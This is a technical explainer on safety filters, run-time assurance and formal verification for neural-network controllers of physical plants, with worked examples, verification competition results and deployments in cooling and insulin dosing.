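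The terminal set can be as small as "standing still in front of the wall" for the car, but the plan must then be long enough to reach it. Braking slows the car by 1 m/s per 0.2-second step, so a filter that plans ten steps ahead can't approve any speed above 10 m/s, and the car in the example needs about 22 steps. A larger terminal set allows a shorter plan. Hobbs and colleagues point out that predictions of a shorter recovery are also less sensitive to noise and model error.

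Model predictive shielding replaces the optimisation with a simulation. The filter predicts the next state under u_des, simulates a fixed backup policy from there, and accepts u_des if the simulated trajectory stays within the limits and ends in a safe state. Otherwise it applies the backup policy's input. In the car example, it would reject +2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², whereas the other filters would still let the car speed up slightly. If the untrusted controller kept outputting +2 m/s², the car would brake for three steps, accelerate for one, and then brake until it had almost stopped, about 20 cm from the wall.

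| Filter | Representation of the safe set | Work in advance | Work at each step | Limit in high dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi | Values on a grid; the largest safe set | Very heavy | A look-up and a small search | The grid grows exponentially |
| Barrier function | A function b; usually a smaller set | Finding b | A one-step problem, often a quadratic program | Cheap to run, but b becomes hard to find |
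| Predictive filter | Implicit: a safe plan exists | A small terminal set | A full planning problem | The solver may be too slow, especially for nonlinear plants |
| Shielding | Implicit: the backup policy recovers | A backup policy and a terminal set | One simulation | Scales well, but covers only what the backup policy can rescue |

For a plant with more than a few state variables, the choice is usually between the last three. Shielding seems the easiest to justify to an outsider, because it only requires showing that one known manoeuvre still works.

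### Filters inside the network

A filter that corrects a finished network may correct it often and spoil its performance. Some researchers therefore make the correction the network's last layer and train through it. For a single linear constraint a·u ≤ c, the layer leaves an acceptable output y alone and moves any other output to the nearest point on the limit:

u = y − a(a·y − c)/|a|².

Zhao, Lee and colleagues extend this to many constraints in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026). Their layer computes a corrected output for each single constraint and each of the largest combinations of constraints, discards any output that breaks another constraint, and picks the remaining one closest to y. It does this without running a solver while the plant is operating. With 20 constraints and four inputs, there are 4,865 candidates, compared with 6,195 in their earlier design.

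The network learns α together with the policy because engineers who set it by hand are often too cautious. Zhao and colleagues trained each controller five times on a simple simulated plant. The networks with the constraint layer never broke a constraint they were trained on and had the lowest average cost. An ordinary quadratic-program filter with fixed settings had a higher average cost and took longer to run, and a plain network trained with penalties broke some constraints.

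The layer guarantees that the constraint holds, so safety depends on whether the constraint is the right one. The theorem assumes that b is valid and that at every state some permitted input meets all constraints at once. Training could undermine the second assumption, because the learned factor in α can take any value. If it became negative, the constraint would require the car's remaining room to grow while the car is still moving, but even full braking only keeps that room constant.

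### Simplex and run-time assurance

The Simplex architecture switches between two controllers instead of correcting an input. Aviation engineers call the wider family of such arrangements run-time assurance. The primary controller may be too complex to verify. A backup controller continuously computes a safe response, a monitor watches for approaching violations, and a decision module chooses between the two controllers:

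1. It predicts the next state under the primary controller's input.
2. It tests whether that state is safe, either with a stored formula for the safe set or by simulating the backup controller from there.
3. If the state is safe, the primary controller's input goes to the plant. If not, the backup controller's does.

The rule for switching back to the untrusted controller also matters. An unlatched design switches back as soon as the test passes again, while a latched design stays in recovery until a separate condition is met, such as the completion of a manoeuvre or a person's decision to resume.

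Some engineers verify the backup controller, the monitor and the switch to a high standard. Others, Hobbs and colleagues write, leave the backup controller unverified as well. The backup then only proposes recoveries, the monitor simulates each one, and the plant can always follow the last approved recovery. This is the reserve plan described in the previous section, and it allows even the backup to be a neural network.

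An aircraft may need several monitors at once, for the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Separate modules are easier to verify, but their recovery manoeuvres can conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone, a modular design might avoid the ground first and cross the boundary. An integrated design could find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost much more and take longer to develop.

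#### Monitors for failed sensors and unfamiliar inputs

The filter also needs to detect when its information is unreliable. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks for missing "heartbeat" signals, stale readings and values outside a reasonable range. An interlock monitor blocks recovery actions when they would be dangerous, for example while one robot is physically connected to another.

A camera image can pass all these checks and still be unlike anything in a network's training data. Monitors for unfamiliar inputs compute a score and raise an alarm above a threshold. One common score takes the numbers z that the network's inner layers produce and measures how far they lie from the training average μ, relative to their usual spread Σ:

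D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Other monitors use the disagreement within an ensemble, or the error of a second network that tries to reconstruct the image after compressing it.

The monitor's threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed detections. At ten images a second, a monitor that flags 0.1% of ordinary images raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Waiting for several flagged images in a row would reduce false alarms, but at 20 m/s the vehicle travels 20 m for every second of waiting. The estimate can also be right for an unfamiliar image or wrong for a familiar one. On the wet road, a monitor that receives only speed and distance would find nothing unusual to flag.

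If the network only proposes control inputs, the filter already protects the plant from an unsafe input prompted by an unusual image. The monitor becomes essential when a network supplies the state estimate the filter relies on.

### Auto GCAS: a filter that overrides pilots

In the best-documented safety filter in service, the untrusted controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts when a fighter jet is about to hit the ground and, at the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to pilots flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground.

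In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him three times to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over around the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognized the danger and given the right order, but he could not control the student's aircraft.

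Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, so one count is probably older. Both sources count only successes. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent and the number of unnecessary pull-ups.

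The flight tests are more informative about reliability. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports no failures in 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 evaluated flights, in a campaign that ended in 2010. If the pull-ups were representative and independent, the failure rate per pull-up is below about 1 in 550 with 95% confidence.

A similar system for older F/A-18 Hornets went through 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025, according to *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) by NAVAIR, the US Navy's aircraft command. Thirty-two flights tested the system's logic in different dives and recoveries, 16 checked for unnecessary warnings and recoveries over desert and mountains, and 16 tested full performance. The team completed 177 test points and found only minor anomalies. The Navy also wants Auto GCAS on newer jets. In its 2026 budget request,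 quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the Navy argues that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. Aviation Week reports that the Navy will begin to install it.

The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Pilots can switch the system off, interrupt a recovery or choose smaller safety margins for low flying. It stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

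To find out when an automatic recovery interferes with the pilot, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these runs, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an automatic recovery that starts after that point does not interfere.

All these hardware figures come from filters that back up human pilots. They show that a filter can safely take control at the last moment using a simple, well-understood manoeuvre. They are weaker evidence for a filter behind a neural network, because pilots rarely come close to the ground by mistake, while a policy trained to be fast may operate near the safety limit constantly.

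### When the filter is wrong

With a safety filter, the filter must be proven safe instead of the policy, and that proof relies on an accurate model and accurate inputs. A filter that used the dry-road model would brake too late on the wet road, and one that used the faulty camera network's distance estimate would intervene 4 m too late. Auto GCAS likewise relies on accurate navigation, knowledge of the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain.

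Still, the filter's designers have an easier task than before. As in the two-model design, they need a bound on the weakest braking but can ignore how the policy works. All three main filters have robust versions that allow for bounded errors but intervene earlier. A separate sensor is again the remedy for errors in the state estimate. The same reasoning supports separate shutdown equipment, and a later section discusses its value for a safety case.

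### Caution, chatter and deadlock

Robust margins can make a filter too cautious for people to accept. How much caution they accept depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, because a needless reopening delays the lift by only a few seconds. A needless pull-up by Auto GCAS is unacceptable to a fighter pilot on a low-level run.

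Switching between two controllers can also make the plant chatter, which wears out actuators and alarms passengers. Designers reduce this by requiring a larger safety margin before control returns to the policy (hysteresis), or by blending the two inputs near the boundary. Barrier-function filters intervene more gradually, but Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, point out that the solution of a quadratic program can change abruptly, or even jump, as the state changes. They propose a smooth controller that minimises an objective that becomes infinite at every constraint boundary, so its input stays strictly within the constraints. Computing this input takes time, so they train a network to approximate it. The network's output alone no longer guarantees that the constraints are met, but it can serve as a solver's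 initial guess.

A filter can keep the plant safe at every step and still leave it stuck. For example, a robot whose controller keeps trying to go straight through an obstacle may stand in front of it forever. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most driving filters check for collisions and road boundaries but ignore whether the vehicle can still finish its mission. It proposes also checking each high-level command against the mission, including whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints within the remaining budget. This check is worth adding, but it requires a model of the mission, which makes the trusted module larger.

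### Policies that lean on the filter

A policy that trains behind a filter never experiences the crashes the filter prevents, so it may not learn to avoid them. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concludes that training with run-time assurance always carries a risk of dependence. In an experiment on a simulated cart with a pole, *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed the filter's override and the related penalty. A measure of how far the state strayed from its target rose from 2.95 to 5.81. The policy performed better with the filter, but the experiment changed training as well as operation, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from dependence.

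Training without the filter also has drawbacks. *FAITH* (2026), which learns a filter and a policy together, tested a version whose policy did not train through the filter. Task performance fell because the policy never adapted to the filter's corrections. Safety also became slightly worse, probably because the policy proposed more unsafe inputs and the filter's training data then contained more of them. When a new policy trained through the learned filter, with the filter held fixed, safety reached 99.98% and 100% in two simulated tasks.

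A policy's dependence on its safety filter does no harm while the filter works, but it removes the second line of defence if the filter fails. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in a thousand, at random. If the policy makes one such request a year, the filter fails on average once in a thousand years. If the policy makes one a minute, the filter fails about every 17 hours. Designers can discourage dependence by penalising interventions during training, and operators can count interventions afterwards, since a rising count is a sign of dependence. A test commander quoted by AFRL gives pilots a similar warning, that they cannot use Auto GCAS "as a crutch".

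### Plants that cannot stop

Every filter needs a safe state or path to which it can take the plant. A car or a hovering drone can often stop. Fixed-wing aircraft can't, so their filters use circling patterns, and spacecraft filters use orbits that keep clear of other craft without thrust. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a spacecraft has to stay at least 0.5 km from another, and the filter passes an input only if the spacecraft can still reach such an orbit.

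Many fallbacks are safe only for a while. A circling aircraft runs out of fuel, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may avoid the obstacle ahead and be hit from behind. In a chemical reactor, the reaction continues after the feed is closed, so a filter has to keep enough cooling in reserve to absorb the remaining heat. If disturbances or failures can use up that reserve, no safe set exists for the filter to enforce. Designers then have to change the plant, for example by adding a second cooling circuit, or restrict the conditions in which it runs.

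## What can be proved about a neural network controller before it is switched on?

Engineers use formal verification to try to prove, before the plant runs, that a network will not need a safety filter to correct it during operation. Verification software can bound the outputs of networks with millions of parameters for every input in a given range. Proving that a plant stays safe under a network's control is harder. In the main competition for such proofs, the networks have at most about a thousand neurons and the proofs cover no more than 20 seconds of operation. Learned certificates can extend a proof to all future time. But every proof is about a mathematical model, and someone still has to check how well the model matches the real plant, its sensors and its software.

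### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

An open-loop question is about the network alone, for example whether its output stays within limits for every input in a given range. A closed-loop question is about the network and the plant together, such as whether the plant stays within its limits from every starting state in a given set.

Suppose a car approaches the wall at 20 m/s, and a network with two neurons sets its braking u (in m/s²) from the distance d (in metres):

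u = 2.5 max(0, 42 − d) − 2.5 max(0, 40 − d).

Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The car coasts beyond 42 m, brakes harder as the distance falls from 42 to 40 m, and brakes fully at 40 m or less. The brakes accept commands from 0 to 5 m/s². Testing individual distances can't prove that the network keeps its commands within that range everywhere between 36 and 44 m, because there are infinitely many distances to test.

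Interval bounds replace each number in the calculation with a range:

- 42 − d lies between −2 and 6, so the first neuron outputs between 0 and 6.
- 40 − d lies between −4 and 4, so the second neuron outputs between 0 and 4.
- The command u therefore lies between −2.5 × 4 = −10 and 2.5 × 6 = 15.

These bounds are correct but too wide to be useful. The upper bound combines the first neuron's output at 36 m with the second neuron's output beyond 40 m, even though the car can't be in both places at once.

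Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by keeping every bound as a straight-line function of d. Between 36 and 44 m, the first neuron's output never exceeds 0.75(44 − d), the line that joins its values at the two ends. The second neuron's output is never less than a(40 − d), for any slope a between 0 and 1. Together these give

u ≤ 2.5[0.75(44 − d) − a(40 − d)].

With a = 0.75, the distance cancels out, leaving u ≤ 7.5. The same method gives a lower bound of −2.5. Other slopes give valid but looser bounds, so verification software adjusts the slopes automatically.

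Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem. Below 40 m both neurons are active, and u is exactly 2.5(42 − d) − 2.5(40 − d) = 5. From 40 to 44 m the second neuron outputs zero, and the linear bounds for the first put u between 0 and 5. In both halves u stays within the limits, which completes the proof. If either half had remained undecided, the software would have kept splitting it until it had proved every part or found an input that breaks a limit.

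The number of parts can double with each neuron that may be on or off within the range. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every network. In practice, most parts can be decided early with good linear bounds.

### What open-loop tools can settle

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools performed on such questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some allowed only one pixel to change.

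Several verification benchmarks come from control. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first checks of its properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Nine tools settled all 60 cases for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Open-loop verification is therefore practical for networks of the size usually used to imitate MPC.

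### From the network to the plant

An open-loop proof is not enough, because the same two-neuron network, with the same bounds on its output, can stop the car in time or let it hit the wall depending on how often the controller updates its command. If it updates every 0.1 seconds, the car stops in time from any distance of 40 m or more. If it updates every 0.2 seconds, a car measured at 42 m coasts to 38 m before its next command and hits the wall at 4.5 m/s.

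To answer the closed-loop question, software computes the reachable set, which contains every state the plant can be in at each moment:

1. It starts with a set of states, such as all distances within half a metre of 60 m.
2. It bounds the network's output over this set.
3. It computes a set that contains every state the plant can reach during the next control period under any of those outputs.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 from the new set until the time horizon ends.

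If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the plant will stay safe for that length of time, whichever starting state it begins in. If one does, the plant may be able to reach the forbidden state, or the computed set may be larger than the true one.

The computed sets tend to grow because each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation. For example, the textbook plant x⁺ = x + u has an MPC policy that is u = −0.6x near zero. If x is between −1 and 1, the next state is 0.4x, which lies within ±0.4. Software that bounds x and u separately doesn't account for u's dependence on x, so it adds the range of x, ±1, to the range of u, ±0.6, and gets ±1.6. After five steps its range is ±5.56, while the true states lie within about ±0.01.

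The shape of the set also matters. If the plant turns a square set of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide, and the next step starts from this larger box. After ten such steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square. Tools reduce this growth by using more flexible shapes or by expressing later states as functions of the starting state. They can also split the starting set into many smaller sets, but the number of sets grows quickly with the number of state variables.

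### The 2026 closed-loop competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax) worked on closed-loop questions. All ran on the same hardware, on 12 benchmarks. Three benchmarks include a network trained from MPC: a cruise controller, a unicycle model of a car, and a cart with a rotating weight (known as TORA). In the cruise-control benchmark, one car is following another at 30 m/s when the lead car suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds.

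The table gives each tool's verdict and computing time for some of the benchmarks. A dash means that the tool reported no result.

| Benchmark (state variables, time covered) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6, 5 s) | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s | Proved, 0.1 s |
| Unicycle (4, 10 s) | Proved, 8.0 s | Proved, 10.5 s | Proved, 7.1 s | – |
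| TORA, MPC-trained (4, 20 s) | Proved, 9.0 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 66 s | – |
| Quadrotor (12, 5 s) | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Undecided | – |
| Spacecraft docking (4, 40 s) | Undecided | – | Undecided | – |
| Airplane (12, 2 s) | Refuted, 6.8 s | Refuted, 6.1 s | Refuted, 1.9 s | – |
| Navigation, standard network (4, 6 s) | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Undecided | – |
| Navigation, robust network (4, 6 s) | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s | Proved, 33 s |

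The quadrotor results depended heavily on the method. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour to prove the property for the full starting set, which it split into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each direction.

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computed grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set also leaves little room for over-approximation, because its fastest states have a speed of 0.396 m/s and the limit at the starting position closest to the target is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach completed a proof after the range of starting speeds was halved.

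The airplane controller breaks its specification. When JuliaReach started with every variable at its highest value, the aircraft left its permitted sideways range within 0.7 seconds. But that start includes roll, pitch and yaw angles of 57 degrees, which are already at the permitted limit. The violation may therefore be due as much to the specification as to the network.

#### When the pilot is part of the loop

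One benchmark includes a person's response. VerticalCAS is a set of networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate within a permitted range. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and descends towards it. The networks must keep the two at least 100 feet apart vertically.

CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same results. If the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, the networks keep the aircraft apart at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, but not at 25.5 or 28.5. If the pilot always picks the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together, they do so only at 19.5. Safety at 22.5 feet per second therefore depends on how the pilot follows the advice, which a proof for the middle acceleration alone would not show.

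#### Training a network to be easier to verify

The two navigation networks are the same size and do the same task, steering a robot around an obstacle to a goal. The standard network learned from individual states, while the robust one learned from small sets of states, with each training update accounting for every output the network might produce across the set. This discourages sharp changes in the output, so the computed sets grow more slowly. CORA ran about 180 times faster on the robust network, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 parts instead of 640.

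Sasaki and colleagues don't compare how well the two networks navigate, so it is unclear how much this training harms navigation, if at all. In image classification, such training can greatly reduce accuracy. In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a classifier trained to withstand small pixel changes was right on 84% of test images, and one trained to withstand changes four times as large was right on only 57%. A designer who needs a proof should still probably plan for it during training, since a finished network may be too hard to verify.

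#### How much of the operating range do the proofs cover?

Each of these proofs covers only a small set of starting states. For the unicycle, the starting positions span 5 cm along each axis, the headings 0.01 radians and the speeds 0.01 m/s. Covering a 10 m square, all headings and speeds up to 2 m/s would take about five billion such sets. At JuliaReach's 7.1 seconds per set, checking them all would take more than 1,100 years on one machine. Larger sets might work in easy regions, but a proof from one small set is closer to a very thorough test of one scenario than to approval of the controller.

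Progress is also slow. The 2026 competition reused the benchmarks of 2025, and the verdicts were essentially the same, although JuliaReach became much faster.

### Reasoning over all time steps at once

CLIPPER, software published in September 2026, applies the methods of open-loop verification to the closed loop. It joins the network and the plant's equations at every time step into one large graph (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*). It then passes linear bounds through the whole graph, which keeps track of how later states depend on the starting state. When the bounds are too loose, it can split a neuron's range, the starting set or the set of states at an intermediate step. With the same number of splits, allowing intermediate ones made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

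They tested CLIPPER on 12 cases from the competition's 2025 edition, with time advancing in discrete steps. In four of these cases, sampled runs indicated that the specification doesn't hold. CLIPPER certified six of the other eight, and CORA certified five. On cruise control, CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds and CORA took 60, but on the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13. Neither tool could certify the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA did better on vehicles that turn because CLIPPER still reports each reachable set as an upright box.

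Three of the four specifications that fail in discrete time hold in the competition's continuous-time version, including one for a pendulum. The discrete version approximates the plant's motion by holding its rate of change constant during each step. The pendulum specification fails again in immrax, which treats the network as updating its command continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. The result therefore depends on how the model represents time, so engineers have to match the model to the real controller's timing.

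### Certificates for all future time

A reachable-set proof holds only up to its time horizon. If a cruise controller is proved safe for five seconds, the car might still hit the one in front in the sixth. If the final reachable set lies inside the starting set, the same argument can be applied repeatedly, and the proof covers all time. Otherwise, engineers can look for a certificate, a function of the state whose properties guarantee safety or stability without following the plant step by step.

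A Lyapunov function V certifies stability. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the plant can take. For the textbook plant under its MPC policy, V = x² works near zero, because each step reduces V from x² to (0.4x)² = 0.16x². A barrier function, which the safety filters in the previous section use, certifies that the plant never leaves a safe set.

For complicated plants, engineers train a network to serve as the certificate and then verify it. A common procedure alternates between the two steps:

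1. Train the network to meet the certificate's conditions at sampled states.
2. Use a verifier to search the whole region for a state where a condition fails.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and train again. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

For the car, suppose training produces b = d − 0.09v² instead of the exact barrier function, d − 0.1v². At 36 m and 20 m/s, b is zero, so the car is on the edge of the supposed safe set. Even under full braking, b changes at the rate −v + 0.9v = −2, and the car leaves the set. The verifier returns this state as a counterexample. A more cautious function, b = d − 0.11v², passes because full braking makes b grow at 0.1v. At 20 m/s it requires 44 m, while the exact function requires 40 m.

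Checking a barrier function in continuous time requires bounds on the network's output and on how fast that output changes. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) derives linear bounds for both and combines them with linear bounds on the plant's equations. The method divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and splits any piece where the bounds are inconclusive.

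With two hidden layers of 64 neurons, verification took 1.7 seconds on one benchmark and 5.8 on another. An older kind of solver, which works with the exact nonlinear formulas, took 635 and 1,820 seconds for the same networks. A larger network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds to verify, and the older solver did not finish in the time allowed. The hardest benchmark took 36 minutes and required about three million pieces, though its network had only two layers of 64 neurons. The plant and the conditions can evidently affect verification time more than the size of the network does.

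VNN-COMP also had a benchmark of 12 safety certificates for plants with two to six state variables, each of which must hold throughout a bounded state space. Three tools settled all 12, proving six valid and six invalid, so a trained certificate that nobody has verified is weak evidence of safety. Another benchmark tests whether a Lyapunov function certifies a network that flies a quadrotor in two dimensions. Two tools settled all 80 cases, proving 68, and no other tool proved any. These certificates cover whole regions of states for all time, so they are more useful to a designer than proofs from small starting sets, but they are available only for fairly small plants.

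### Errors in the plant model

A certificate still depends on the accuracy of the plant model. If worn brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s², the car needs 44.4 m to stop, and the two-neuron network starts full braking too late, even though the proof remains correct for the car as modelled.

Some competition models differ greatly from real machines. The airplane benchmark sets the mass, the main moments of inertia and the strength of gravity to 1. The Lyapunov benchmark uses a small neural network to model the quadrotor's physics. The tools prove that the controller stabilises this model, but the proof doesn't cover the difference between the model and a real quadrotor.

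The usual remedy is to include a bounded disturbance, as in constraint tightening. The unicycle benchmark allows an error of up to 0.0001 in the acceleration, and CLIPPER can include a set of disturbances at every step. The bound has to come from measurements, so it has the same difficulties as a learned prediction model. A wider bound makes the reachable sets grow faster, so a case that was proved may become undecided when a realistic disturbance is included.

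### Errors in the state estimate

Most of these proofs assume that the network receives the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, drop this assumption. They treat the sensors, the estimator and the controller as one function whose external input is the estimation error. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability then computes the worst error at every moment, as it does for disturbances. If the controller is a neural network, a verification tool first bounds its commands over all estimates possible for a given true state, and the reachability calculation assumes the worst command within those bounds.

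The hand calculation above includes this step for the earlier example's camera error of up to 4 m. When the car is actually 40 m from the wall, the network receives a distance between 36 and 44 m, so its command may be anything from 0 to 5 m/s². In the worst case, the car coasts when it should be braking fully. The analysis allows the error to take any value within the bound at every moment, so it also covers errors that persist from one image to the next.

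Lin and colleagues apply the method to a taxiing aircraft with a camera on its wing and to a rover steered by a neural network. They point out that the designer can always make the error bound large enough to cover every error that occurs in service, though this makes the result more conservative. The designer still has to know how large the bound needs to be.

Another approach includes the images in the proof. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. In 8 of 21 cases, the best tools proved that the estimate stays within its tolerance, and in 12 they found counterexamples. Such a proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so it covers low sun or a dirty lens only if the generator has learned to produce that effect.

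### Errors in the code and the verifier

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact numbers, but computers round after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of S-shaped "sigmoid" functions that take longer to compute. In exact arithmetic, this function never decreases as x grows, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing would therefore be wrong for the controller's software.

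They also tested whether software verifiers, which analyse program code directly, could close this gap. They ran eight tools on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Proving properties of a whole network controller's code is therefore still not feasible for most designs.

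For control, rounding alone is probably the smallest of these problems. An error of less than one part in a million in a braking command changes the stopping distance by a fraction of a millimetre, and a proof with a small margin still holds despite it. Wrong units or a faulty type conversion can do far more damage. Manino and colleagues mention a conversion error that destroyed a rocket worth $370 million.

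Rounding also makes it harder to judge the verifiers. In VNN-COMP's cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of 50 properties, while two other tools reported counterexamples to 17. That adds up to 51, so the tools' results conflicted on at least one property, yet none received a penalty. This is probably because, under the competition's rules, a counterexample that misses by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't count as evidence against a tool that proved the property.

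Other errors were plain mistakes. Across the competition's main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had none. An engineer who relies on a single verifier therefore risks being misled by a bug in it. Running a second, independently written tool reduces that risk. In the longer term, the organisers want to require every tool to output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

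## Where do learned controllers already run, and what are they allowed to do?

Learned controllers already run cooling plants and a distillation column. They have also held fusion plasmas for up to about a second at a time and dosed insulin in small trials. In the industrial plants they may change only certain settings within fixed limits, and operators can switch back to the older controller. Few are learned MPC in the strict sense. Most come from reinforcement learning, and Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in guarantee for its most common form, which learns without a model of the plant. Safety therefore depends mostly on the equipment and people around the network.

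### Learned MPC on a server floor

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, describe a trial of MPC with a learned linear model in a large data centre. Their controller sets the fan speed and water valve of each of the many dozens of air-handling units on a server floor, and replans every 30 seconds. The team considered a neural network but expected it to need more data and to be harder to plan with.

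For data collection, the fans and valves varied at random for three hours, within a range based on past operation and with a cap on each change. The planner must stay within the same limits, but temperature and air pressure appear only in its cost function. The planning problem always has a solution, because leaving every fan and valve unchanged breaks no limit, but a permitted plan could still overheat the servers.

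Each test lasted about a day, and the team compared one of them with a week under the old controllers. The new controller cost 6% less to run than the old ones with the same kind of temperature target, and about 9% less when it controlled the air temperature at the servers directly. It did worse than the old controllers when the incoming water was cold and the servers were lightly loaded. The planner's cost function fell by 17.9% in the trial, from 142.2 to 116.7. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports this as a "rigorously documented" cost reduction, but the figure doesn't measure money.

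The trial also showed that records from a well-run plant can be poor training data. A model fitted to a week of the old controllers' records gave worse control than the model fitted to three hours of random variation, despite having 56 times as much data. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that the records barely showed the effect of moving a fan or valve.

### A network in place of MPC, in insulin pumps

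Approximate MPC has been used on few real machines, among which Schoellig and colleagues name power electronics, robots and electronic control units for cars. It has also been used to dose insulin in patients. Automated insulin systems read a glucose sensor and adjust a pump, and some use MPC to choose the dose. In a pilot randomised trial that *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* summarises, a neural network replaced an established MPC algorithm and needed a sixth of the computation. Patients' glucose was in the target range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with MPC. It was dangerously low 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with MPC.

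A later system, AIDANET, uses an 11-kilobyte network, about 1/300 the size of the previous version. Six adults used it for a week in their daily lives. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and that the two never differed when glucose was low. This is a measured error rather than a proven bound. If the pump doses every five minutes, about three doses a day differ by more than 0.032 units. A week of use by six patients is also too little to reveal a rare but serious overdose.

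### Cooling plants: predict, discard, choose

Google's better-known cooling system controls the plant that supplies the chilled water. In 2016 it only gave advice, but operators found that carrying out the advice took too much effort and asked whether the system could act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes, neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from many possible actions. The software discards actions with low confidence estimates and those that would break the operators' limits, then sends the best remaining one to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits. Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its old rules. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the plant automatically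 switches to a neutral state.

Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the plant allows, which reduced the savings. The company reports that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. These figures compare the sites with their own past performance, so other changes there may explain part of the gain.

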